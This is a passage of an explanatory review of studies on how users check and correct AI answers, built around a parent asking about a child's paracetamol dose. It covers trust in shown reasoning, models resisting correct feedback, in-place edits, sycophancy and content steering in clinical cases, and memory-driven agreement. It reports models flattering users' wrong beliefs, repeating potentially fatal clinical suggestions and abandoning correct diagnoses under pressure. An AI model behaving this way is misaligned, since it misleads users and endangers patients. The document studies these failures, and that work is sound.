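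Users who are shown the arguments against an answer have a reason to doubt it, even when they can't find one themselves. A visible contradiction may have the same effect. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, also found little benefit from showing the reasoning. In it, 559 people solved ten logic problems like those in the American law-school entrance test. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning alongside each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning before each answer. Summaries raised trust but did not change people's scores. With an open-weight model that reasoned at length,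 the full reasoning lowered scores. All groups considerably overestimated how well they had done. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that systems should ask users for their own reasoning first.

### Wrong reasons for a right answer

In these experiments, the researchers knew which answers or steps were wrong, so they could count how many of these errors people caught. Other studies measure trust instead, and the two measures can give conflicting results.

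Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people ask a chatbot factual questions and decide whether to accept its answers. The researchers varied whether the reasoning shown with each answer was correct or flawed, and whether it ended with a statement of confidence, a statement of doubt or neither. They also varied whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a short delay or when the participant clicked a button. Each participant saw all six combinations of correctness and stated confidence, but only one kind of timing.

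| Reasoning shown | Answers accepted | Trust in the information, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 |
| Ends with confidence | 96% | 4.14 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 |
| Ends with doubt | 84% | 3.75 |

Timing made no significant difference. A single sentence about the model's confidence changed acceptance by 12 points, while an actual flaw changed it by eight. That sentence contained no evidence about the question, so a user who relies on it can lose trust in good reasoning or gain trust in bad reasoning.

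Participants never had to say which step was wrong, so the 86% can't be read as the share of people who missed the flaw. In the researchers' example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, then notes that it is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. A participant could spot the false statement about California and still sensibly accept the answer, and most people can answer that question without any reasoning.

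Some participants clearly did notice mistakes. Several described reasoning that contradicted the final answer and said it made them wary. Many said they read the steps to audit the model, and asked for separate steps so they could see where an answer went wrong. In these comments, people describe what they believe they do, and Schröppel's participants also believed that structured steps were more useful.

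Knowing a subject doesn't fully protect people from a persuasive explanation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people gave 3,000 ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to common-sense questions. Ratings shifted when an answer came with a model's argument for or against it, even though the questions needed no special knowledge. The paper suggests the risk may be greater in technical fields, where readers have less knowledge to check the argument against.

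### Choosing between two answers with sources

In retrieval, the mistake may be in the sources rather than the reasoning. Łajewska and Balog ran the closest test of whether explanations help people see this. People chose between two RAG answers before and after seeing an explanation. For each of 30 questions, an automated system generated a better answer from relevant passages that covered the question well, and a weaker one that either covered a single aspect or came from the model's training without any passages.

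There were three kinds of explanation. Source explanations listed the supporting passages, grounding explanations linked individual statements to passages, and coverage explanations indicated whether the answer dealt with several aspects of the topic and, if not, identified something it had missed. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without an explanation and 165 with one. They switched outright from the weaker answer to the better one most often with grounding explanations (27 times), followed by source (23) and coverage (19) explanations.

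That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that people can find flaws in sources, because the explanations told them about the flaws. For example, an answer with no passages behind it carried a notice that it had no traceable origin. Every notice was accurate, whereas a real system would have to detect such problems itself. Participants also judged the same pair again right after seeing the notice, which may have hinted at the response the researchers wanted. Six of the 21 participants supplied 60% of the comparisons.

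Even when the flaw was explained, people didn't choose the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Their comments suggest that some preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave practical advice. Specific examples made an answer seem trustworthy, whether or not they were accurate. Broad coverage impressed some people but annoyed others when it strayed from the question, as when someone who wanted meat dishes got a general answer. Participants often relied on sources to choose between answers to factual questions, but saw no need for them on questions such as which Marvel film is best. People who already knew something about a topic sometimes trusted that knowledge over the explanation. Łajewska and Balog didn't measure prior knowledge, so they can't say how often it led people to the right choice.

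Clarity and practical detail would make the wrong answer more convincing in Ella's case. "Up to one gram, every four to six hours" is easy to act on, while a parent using a children's leaflet may have to find a weight or age band in a table. A source or grounding explanation probably wouldn't help, because the one-gram figure comes from a genuine leaflet. To notice the mistake, the parent would have to open that leaflet and see the words "for adults". A coverage notice that named "children" as a missing topic would let the parent see the problem without medical knowledge. But the system would first have to recognise that Ella is a child, which it failed to do when it wrote the search query.

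## Does the model act on a correct correction?

Suppose Ella's parent notices the words "for adults" and replies, "She is four, so use the children's dose." The correction is right, and the children's leaflet is in the prompt. The model could still repeat the adult dose, or change the dose and get something else wrong.

In Schröppel's study, many corrections failed even after the user had noticed the error, but the cause could have been either the user's comment or the model. To measure how often a model fails to use a good correction, researchers have to make sure the correction is right, so they usually have a program with the answer key write it.

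### Ten rounds of informed feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, built a test of this kind. A solver model attempts a problem. If it gets the answer wrong, it receives feedback and tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in the prompt. The cycle ends when the answer is right or after ten rounds. The researchers compared three grades of feedback:

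| Grade | Who writes it | What the solver learns |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Nobody (it is a fixed sentence) | That its answer is wrong |
| Self-generated | The solver itself, after seeing the correct answer | Which step went wrong and how to fix it |
| Strong-model | GPT-4.1 mini, after seeing the correct answer | Which step went wrong and how to fix it |

For the second and third grades, the writer also saw a worked solution if the test had one. A filter masked the final answer so that the solver couldn't copy it.

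Better feedback raised scores substantially. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with the strongest feedback, 26.7 points more than with binary feedback. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

Jiang and colleagues compare these results with a target accuracy, the accuracy an ideal model would reach if it took in all the feedback it received. The target is below 100% when some of the feedback is faulty. Suppose a model still fails 20 of 100 problems after ten rounds, and the feedback was wrong on five of those. An ideal model would have solved the other 15, so the target is 95% and the model is 15 points short.

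All the models fell short of the target on all nine tests. Even the best models ended 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA, and they made most of their progress in the first two to four rounds. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME shortfall is about five to seven problems.

The smaller shortfall, on GPQA, is stranger because each question has only four options, so a program that knew no science could score 100% by its fourth attempt just by crossing off each rejected option. On multiple-choice tests, the models often chose the same one or two letters again after learning that those answers were wrong.

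The researchers also had another model, o4-mini, label the cause of failure for each problem that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, it attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to Claude not taking in good feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 96% of the labels.

The researchers use "resistance" both for a model that stubbornly keeps its answer and for one that accepts a comment but can't carry out the next step. The second problem may be why no model passed 20% on multiplication in an unfamiliar number system. A model may also have a good reason to resist. In one of the researchers' examples, Llama 4 Scout gave wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and repeated this answer after a long comment that hinted at another crop without naming it. Wheat is a defensible answer,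 since Norman Borlaug's work on it in Mexico came before the high-yielding rice of the 1960s.

The test included Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4 and Claude 3.7, all released in early 2025 or earlier. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer and stronger models may use good feedback better, so current models could well come closer to their targets.

### Why models keep a wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues first tried to stop the models from repeating themselves. In each round, they slightly raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, but this barely helped. They got better results by generating 25 answers per round and choosing at random among those the model hadn't already tried, but accuracy stayed below the target.

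Tests did not support most of the proposed explanations for why models resist correction. Models didn't resist more on familiar subjects, with familiarity measured by Wikipedia page views, or much more on problems that needed more steps. The questions themselves weren't the cause either, since different models got stuck on different ones. Three Llama models failed 29 GPQA questions between them, but only two of those questions were missed by all three.

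In an earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of the words in a model's first answer, and found no link with resistance to correction. In the published version, they measure it by semantic entropy instead and report that confident answers do resist correction. To measure semantic entropy, a researcher asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning. The entropy is low if nearly all the answers agree and high if they are spread over several meanings.

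If a model recommends one gram for Ella in 19 of 20 samples, its answers have low entropy, and the parent's correction is less likely to work than if the samples were split between one gram and a child's dose. A model's most consistent errors may therefore be the hardest for users to correct.

### Three ways a correction can fail

Another possible cause is the model's earlier wrong answer, which stays in the prompt both in Jiang and colleagues' design and in an ordinary chat. Jeripity Venkata's test gives some reason to suspect this, because models were less likely to follow a document, in this case a false one, after they had answered the question.

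*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a correction works better when the faulty text is removed. It describes three ways a correction sent as a new message can fail. The model may damage correct content, for example by dropping a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol. It may ignore the correction and repeat the adult dose. Or it may correct the single dose but make a new error, such as giving a daily maximum calculated from the adult dose.

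In multi-turn feedback, where the user sends each correction as a new message, the model writes its answer $y_t$ from the question $x$, every earlier answer and every earlier piece of feedback $f$:

$$y_t = \mathcal{M}\big(x,\, (y_0, f_0),\, (y_1, f_1),\, \dots,\, (y_{t-1}, f_{t-1})\big)$$

With an in-place edit, the user changes the faulty part of the answer directly and prunes (deletes) whatever depends on it. The model then continues from the corrected text. If $\tilde y_{t-1}$ is the last answer after editing and pruning, the new answer is that text followed by whatever the model adds:

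$$y_t = \tilde y_{t-1} + \mathcal{M}(x,\, \tilde y_{t-1})$$

The old mistake no longer appears anywhere in the input. In Ella's case, the parent might do this:

| Line of the answer | What the parent does |
|---|---|
| "Paracetamol is suitable for a fever." | Keeps it |
| "The maximum single dose is one gram." | Changes it to "Ella is four, so the adult dose doesn't apply." |
| "She can have up to four grams a day." | Deletes it, because it depends on the line above |

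The model then continues from the second line and can take the dose from the children's leaflet. The parent doesn't need to know the dose but must notice that the third line depends on the second.

Choi and colleagues say that earlier editing tools, including Hippo, leave the old response in the model's input. But Pang and colleagues describe R1 continuing from the edited reasoning, so Hippo seems closer to an in-place edit than Choi and colleagues suggest. The main difference is that Choi and colleagues' users edit the reasoning and the answer together, because the models write their reasoning as part of the visible answer.

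### Measuring each failure on a grid

Overall accuracy can't show which of the three failures occurred. Choi and colleagues therefore used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in each house, what they drink and so on. Every puzzle has one solution, so a program can check each cell of the grid separately.

In the invented puzzle below, a program checked the first response and gave the model two corrections. The name in house 1 is Eric, not Alice, and the drink in house 2 is tea, not water.

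| House | Solution | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eric, milk, chess | Alice, milk, golf | Eric, milk, painting |
| 2 | Alice, tea, golf | Eric, water, chess | Alice, water, chess |
| 3 | Arnold, water, painting | Arnold, tea, painting | Arnold, tea, golf |

The number of correct cells rises from three to four out of nine. Three separate measures reveal much more:

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
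|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preserving ratio (CPR) | Of the cells that were correct, the share that stay correct | 2 of 3 (Arnold and milk stay, but painting in house 3 becomes golf) |
| Feedback acceptance ratio (FAR) | Of the cells that the feedback named, the share that the model corrects | 1 of 2 (Eric, but not tea) |
| Correction through reasoning ratio (CTRR) | Of the wrong cells that the feedback didn't name, the share that the model corrects | 1 of 4 (Alice in house 2) |

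The last measure can include some easy corrections, because once Eric is in house 1, the model has to put Alice in one of the two remaining houses.

In the real puzzles, the program named up to four wrong cells per round and gave their correct values. With multi-turn feedback, the CPR of all three small models stayed above 0.9, but their FAR and CTRR fell as the conversation went on. FAR dropped most sharply between the fifth and ninth rounds. CTRR eventually fell below 0.1, meaning the models corrected fewer than one in ten of the errors the program had not pointed out.

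Even with a high CPR, losses can accumulate over several rounds. At a CPR of 0.95 per round, a user who sends five corrections keeps $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of what was right at the start, unless later rounds restore some of it.

In-place edits produced a higher CTRR in every round and a higher FAR in the later ones. But the models often returned to a cell later in their reasoning and overwrote the correction, much as R1 refused again after researchers replaced its first refusal.

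### What a long conversation does

Choi and colleagues cite earlier work, including Laban and colleagues' *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, which found that over many turns models become less accurate, lose track of instructions and use feedback unreliably. To see how much of this comes from the conversation itself, Choi and colleagues repeated each round with a shorter prompt containing only the puzzle, the latest response and the latest feedback.

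The full conversation history helped models keep cells that were already correct, and this benefit grew as the conversation went on. But in later rounds it made two of the three models, Gemma and Llama, worse at correcting errors that the feedback didn't mention. Its effect on whether models accepted feedback varied by model. The researchers suspect that models copy from their earlier responses, which would preserve both correct and incorrect content, but they didn't test this.

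This may explain why one interviewee in Zhang and colleagues' study could stop a model from reusing old requirements only by starting over. But the model may then lose details settled in earlier rounds.

But dropping the old messages isn't enough by itself. Choi and colleagues also tested memory-based feedback, in which the model sees only its latest response and the last three corrections, then rewrites the whole answer. On ZebraLogic, this did worse than both multi-turn feedback and in-place edits. The latest response still contained the mistake, and the model had to work out where each correction belonged.

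### Where the improvement comes from

Unlike a message, an in-place edit puts the correction where the mistake was and lets the model continue from a context without the mistake. To separate these two differences, Choi and colleagues added a middle condition, in which they sent the edited response to the model as a new message, with the whole conversation still above it. They tested it on 126 GPQA questions without answer options and on 500 hard mathematics problems (MATH-hard).

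| Test and model | First answer | Multi-turn feedback | Edited response sent as a message | Continuation from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| MATH-hard, Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |

With Qwen on GPQA, the in-place edit beat multi-turn feedback by 23.1 points. Putting the correction in the right place accounted for 15.1 points (61.1 − 46.0), and continuing from the clean context accounted for the other 8.0 (69.1 − 61.1). With Gemma, correct placement added 24.6 points, while the clean context added only 1.6, or two questions.

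On MATH-hard, by contrast, the clean context helped more than placing the correction. Placing the correction made no real difference for Qwen (a loss of two problems out of 500), while the clean context added 7.0 points. Gemma gained 1.8 points from placing the correction and 3.0 from the clean context. So neither step accounts for the whole improvement, and their shares depend on the task at least as much as on the model.

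The editing method may explain part of the difference. GPT-5-mini wrote the feedback with access to the true answer, then turned that feedback into an edit by finding the faulty sentence and writing a corrected one. With multi-turn feedback, the small model had to find and correct the sentence itself. A model that solves 5.6% of graduate science questions may not know how to turn a comment about chemistry into a correct sentence, but it could often manage this with comments about mathematics. If so, some of the 24.6 points come from GPT-5-mini's help rather than from putting the correction in the right place.

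GPT-5-mini's edits were unreliable, though. Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded only 40.6% of its edits to Gemma's answers as appropriate on MATH-hard and 53.9% on ZebraLogic. A third of the MATH-hard edits dealt with only part of the feedback, and 39.9% of the ZebraLogic edits left in text that depended on the mistake. Choi and colleagues argue that human experts would make cleaner edits and gain more. That is plausible for experts in the subject, but less so for other users. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study often failed to find the faulty step in plain text, and pruning also requires users to work out which later lines rely on it.

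In-place edits beat multi-turn feedback with all five models in the main experiments, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers lacked the computing power and access to test much larger or commercial models. A stronger model might place corrections well enough by itself that editing in place adds little, or it might copy its old mistakes just as often.

### When the user knows only that something is wrong

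Ella's parent can say that the dose isn't meant for a child, but can't supply the right one. Choi and colleagues tested this situation by removing the suggested fix from the feedback. On ZebraLogic, for example, the program wrote only that the name in house 1 isn't Alice. On GPQA, the loss of the fix mattered far more than the way the correction reached the model:

| Model | Feedback | Multi-turn feedback | In-place edit |
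|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Points out the error and suggests a fix | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Points out the error only | 15.9% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Points out the error and suggests a fix | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Points out the error only | 11.1% | 15.1% |

In-place edits still did better than ordinary messages, by 7.1 points with Qwen and 4.0 with Gemma. The researchers think this is because the model has to reason again once the wrong text is gone, instead of keeping its earlier answer. But without a suggested fix, Qwen's accuracy with in-place edits fell by 46 points, to half its accuracy with ordinary messages that included a fix.

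Both small models relied on what they had learned in training. But if a parent's prompt includes the children's leaflet, the model can look up the dose that the parent can't provide. The benchmarks didn't include such documents, so they may underestimate how much a partial correction can help in a RAG system.

### Experts editing summaries of papers

Choi and colleagues also tried the methods with 15 people who had each written at least one academic paper in English. Gemma-3-27B summarised part of a paper that the participant already knew, and the participant improved the summary in three ways: with messages only, with in-place edits only, and with a free choice between the two. The order varied, and each person rated each method from 1 to 10 on five questions.

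In-place edits scored higher than messages on all five measures, which covered satisfaction with the summary, acceptance of feedback, preservation of correct content, improvements beyond the feedback, and fatigue. The gap was widest for fatigue. After a message, the model rewrote the whole summary, so participants had to reread it all, and some found that it had undone changes they had already accepted. After an in-place edit, the text before the edit stays the same, so the user needs to check only what follows. Because checking takes less effort, it should also be worthwhile more often.

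Free choice between messages and in-place edits scored highest on every question. Many participants used messages to reorganise the summary and in-place edits to polish details. Messages suited them when they knew the direction they wanted but not the exact words, and in-place edits when they could write the fix themselves. One drawback was having to decide which to use each time, and several people edited in place unless that didn't work.

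These are the participants' own ratings, and no outside reader judged whether the summaries had become more accurate. Participants also knew which method they were using, so their expectations could explain part of the difference between methods. Still, this is one of the few studies in which the same people corrected the same model with different kinds of control, and their complaints about repeated mistakes match the puzzle results.

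### What a user can do without an edit button

In-place feedback requires a model to continue from supplied text, and Choi and colleagues report that most commercial providers don't offer an interface for this. Ella's parent therefore probably can't use it in an ordinary chatbot, although many chatbots could support it in principle. Providers may restrict it for safety, because a user could write harmful instructions into the model's answer and have the model continue from there. Choi and colleagues suggest running edits through a safety filter first.

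The parent can approximate this by copying the answer, correcting it and sending it back with a request to finish it. This roughly matches the ablation's middle condition, which produced most of the improvement on GPQA with both models but little or none on MATH-hard. However, the parent would have to make the edit without GPT-5-mini's help, and the old answer would stay in the conversation.

A new chat would also remove the old answer. The parent could paste the corrected text there, or ask the original question again with "aged four" added, provided the new prompt also includes the children's leaflet. Asking again means the parent doesn't have to edit anything, but the model has to write the whole answer again, including the parts it had already got right.

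## What happens when the user's correction is wrong?

Suppose Ella has a fever and keeps touching her ear, and her parent guesses at the cause and types, "It must be an ear infection. What else should I know?" From the symptoms alone, the model might have listed an ear infection, a virus and a urine infection. With the parent's guess in the prompt, it may put the ear infection first and leave out the urine infection, which a doctor would need to test for.

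Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

Content steering occurs when a model reuses diagnoses or suggestions from the user that it would not have produced alone. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, point out that content steering is harder to notice than open agreement. If a parent suggests an ear infection and the model replies, "You're right, it's her ear," the parent can see where the idea came from, but a list headed by "ear infection" looks like the model's own work.

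### How an echo becomes evidence

Say the parent is 60% sure of the ear infection and thinks of the model as a second opinion. The parent assumes it names an ear infection in 80% of cases where the child has one and 20% of cases where she doesn't. When the model agrees, the parent's confidence should then rise to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 86\%$$

But if the model names whatever the parent suggests, it would have said "ear infection" whether or not the child had one. Its agreement is no evidence of an ear infection, and the parent should still be 60% sure. The parent may then tell the model that an ear infection now seems almost certain, which starts the loop again.

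Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this. Let $d_0$ be what the user has already seen and $h^*$ the hypothesis they tell the chatbot, drawn from their own beliefs. If the chatbot generates its reply $d_1$ as though $h^*$ were true, then for any hypothesis $h$, averaged over users,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

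In this model, the users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each user who keeps receiving replies built on the same guess becomes more certain of it. Their only mistake is to treat the replies as independent evidence. The replies don't have to be false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a similar model in which the chatbot picks whatever statement most strengthens the user's belief, and that statement can be true.

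Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 learns nothing, because that sequence fits both the guess and the rule. GPT-5.1 presented a new sequence after each guess:

| How GPT-5.1 chose the sequences | People who found the rule |
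|---|---|
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

With no special instructions, the chatbot did no better than when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths also report that it inflated confidence about as much. The confidence comparison is weaker because 16.1% of the people given random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those given sequences that fitted their guesses.

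### Expert and misleading input in 61 cases

Lopez and colleagues measured what a doctor's views do to a model's answers. They took 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and cut each one off before the doctors began to discuss it. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions:

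| Condition | What the model received besides the case |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Expert input | The diagnoses that the journal's experts considered, including the right one, and the next steps they took |
| Misleading input | The same diagnoses without the right one, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose |

Every prompt that included a clinician's views also told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician, but the models copied anyway. They shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 65.8% of runs without seeing the clinician's list, and in 93.5% after seeing it. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

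On average, expert input raised the chance that a model's list included the right diagnosis by 20.4 points, while misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points. All 21 configurations improved with expert input, by 9.2 to 44.2 points, and 14 did significantly worse with misleading input. GPT-4o fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely fell. The misleading lists were a fairly mild test because they omitted the right diagnosis but didn't argue for a wrong one.

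These were mainly simulations, in which the researchers assembled the clinician's input and nobody acted on the answers. As a check, they also tested GPT-4o with 92 sets of notes that real clinicians had written about six other cases. In 25 of these, the clinician had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o listed the right diagnosis in 96.4% of runs without those 25 sets of notes and in 61.2% with them. Most of the drop came from a single case, where the rate fell from 90.0% to 2.2%, so the average is a poor guide to how bad one case can get.

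### Is it worth telling the model what you think?

A clinician can't know in advance whether their own list is right. If it includes the right diagnosis with probability $p$, the average change in the model's list, in percentage points, is

$$20.4p - 5.4(1-p) = 25.8p - 5.4$$

This is positive when $p$ is above about 21%, so on this calculation even a clinician who gets the diagnosis right only 25% of the time should tell the model what they think.

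The calculation overstates the benefit, because a clinician who already listed the diagnosis gains nothing from hearing it repeated. It matters more whether the diagnosis is on at least one of the two lists. If the clinician has it, it is there whatever the model writes. If the clinician has missed it, only the model can supply it, and these are the cases in which sharing the list costs 5.4 points. Compared with asking the model alone, the change in what the two lists cover together is $-5.4(1-p)$, which is never positive:

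| Clinician's list includes the diagnosis | Change in the model's list | Change in the two lists together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | −2.8 points | −4.9 points |
| 21% | 0 | −4.3 |
| 50% | +7.5 | −2.7 |
| 90% | +17.8 | −0.5 |

If we use GPT-4o's loss of 29.8 points instead of the average loss, the figure for a clinician who is right half the time would be −14.9.

This second calculation is too harsh in one respect, because expert input also made every configuration more likely to rank the right diagnosis first, which helps a clinician decide which of five candidates to pursue. Some of that improvement may come from useful reasoning about the expert's list, but Lopez and colleagues can't separate this from copying. Neither calculation includes bad advice about what to do next.

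### Harmful suggestions

The misleading input contained 246 next steps that clinicians had rated by the worst harm they could cause. Lopez and colleagues counted how many of these each model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs:

| Possible harm | Average of all configurations | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 87.9% | 34.3% |
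| Severe | 41.0% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Most models repeated fewer suggestions as the harm got worse, so they seem to filter out some dangerous advice. GPT-4o's repetition rate hardly fell. Judging by the percentages, the worst category had only 27 suggestions, so one suggestion shifts a model's score there by almost four percentage points.

Not all of this is steering, because a model may propose a harmful step without prompting. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points from its level before the misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by about half a point at most. Gemini's 39.0% for mild harm therefore probably consists mostly of steps that it repeated rarely or would have suggested anyway.

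### When clinician and model argue

In another experiment, the researchers asked each model to pick one diagnosis from its list. A scripted clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had picked correctly. Lopez and colleagues define corrigibility as the share of wrong choices that the model corrects, and resilience as the share of right choices that it keeps. These are the two reliance ratios, RAIR and RSR, except that the model, rather than the user, receives the advice.

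| Model | Corrects a wrong choice | Gives up a right choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 20 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

Llama and GPT-4o give in to nearly any argument, so a clinician who convinces them learns almost nothing about whether the correction is right. More reasoning makes GPT-5 much less likely to give up a right answer, but also much less likely to give up a wrong one. The difference between these two rates shrinks, though the errors that remain after more reasoning may come from harder cases.

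It isn't clear whether users should give reasons for a correction. When a clinician proposed a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned its correct one 45.7% of the time if the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% if not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, at 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons more critically but defer to a bare assertion because it comes from a doctor.

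Choosing a model that resists wrong corrections may not be enough. In tests on 500 medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. The sycophancy rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other kinds of questions.

### Four possible remedies

One option is to have the model reason for longer. This reduced the loss from misleading input from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5, and from 11.7 to 3.9 for Qwen3. It had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro lost little at either setting. In the argument experiment, longer reasoning also made GPT-5 and Qwen3 more resistant to true corrections, so this option suits someone who wants a second opinion better than someone who needs to fix an error.

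An easier option is for users to say that they are unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a statement to the clinician's input that the clinician wasn't confident in it. All three models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the gains from expert input. The researchers also told the models that the clinician was inexperienced, with and without the statement of doubt. Under these prompts, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The prompts were less reliable against potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once without the prompts and 37.0% to 51.9% with them.

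People who are confidently wrong are the least likely to express doubt. But a product could add an expression of doubt to every message that contains a user's theory, since doubt didn't reduce the benefit of good input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. The messages differed in other ways too, so openness may not explain the whole gap.

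The system can also answer the same question many times and keep only the suggestions that recur. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. This exaggerates the benefit to someone who would otherwise ask once, because a step that appears in only one of the 20 runs counts fully towards the 32.1%, although a single answer has only a 5% chance of containing it. The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps from the expert input. It can't remove errors that a model makes consistently, so GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

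The last remedy is for users to ask the model before giving their own view. A model can't copy a list it hasn't been given, so its first answer avoids the 5.4-point loss. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that agree easily, but they didn't test it as a workflow. Some indirect evidence supports it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models agreed more often with a view stated in the first message than with one raised after they had answered. *SWAY* (2026) reports that other experiments found less sycophancy when users asked a question than when they made a statement. Ella's parent could ask, "What could cause a fever in a four-year-old who keeps touching her ear?"

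Even then, the parent needs to keep the first answer, because the model can still drop the urine infection if they later share their theory and ask for a combined list. The model's first answer might also sway the user, which only trials with real users can measure.

### What memory gives away

A neutral question doesn't help if the system has already stored the user's opinion. If the parent mentioned in an earlier chat that Ella's fevers "always come from her ears", the system's memory feature may add that to the prompt.

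Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with 598 questions on science, medicine and morality. The researchers work at Writer, an AI vendor, and the three memory products they tested, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, come from other companies. For each question, they generated a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a plausible misconception. They then put the question to a model with nothing added, with the whole conversation, or with the memories that one of the products had extracted from it. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had got right with nothing added. For GPT-5.2, the rates were:

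| Added to the question | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

(The first row isn't zero because a model's answers vary between runs.) The other four models also became more sycophantic with memory. The effect may be so much larger on the moral questions partly because a model might reasonably treat a stored opinion as a preference to respect. But the researchers chose questions on which people largely agree about the right answer.

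Giving the model the whole conversation did far less damage than giving it a few sentences extracted from that conversation. Bensal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and discard the assistant's objection. When they replaced Mem0's memories with a summary of similar length that covered both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the system recalled facts just as well.

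Mem0's rate on moral questions was 6.9% when the assistant objected and the simulated user admitted the mistake, compared with 42.1% when the user didn't back down. This supports correcting a false memory with an explicit statement, such as "the rash was her cousin's", though the simulated users made their corrections in the original conversation, not months later. Memory also helped when the stored belief was correct, fixing 38–43% of the science answers that the model had got wrong.

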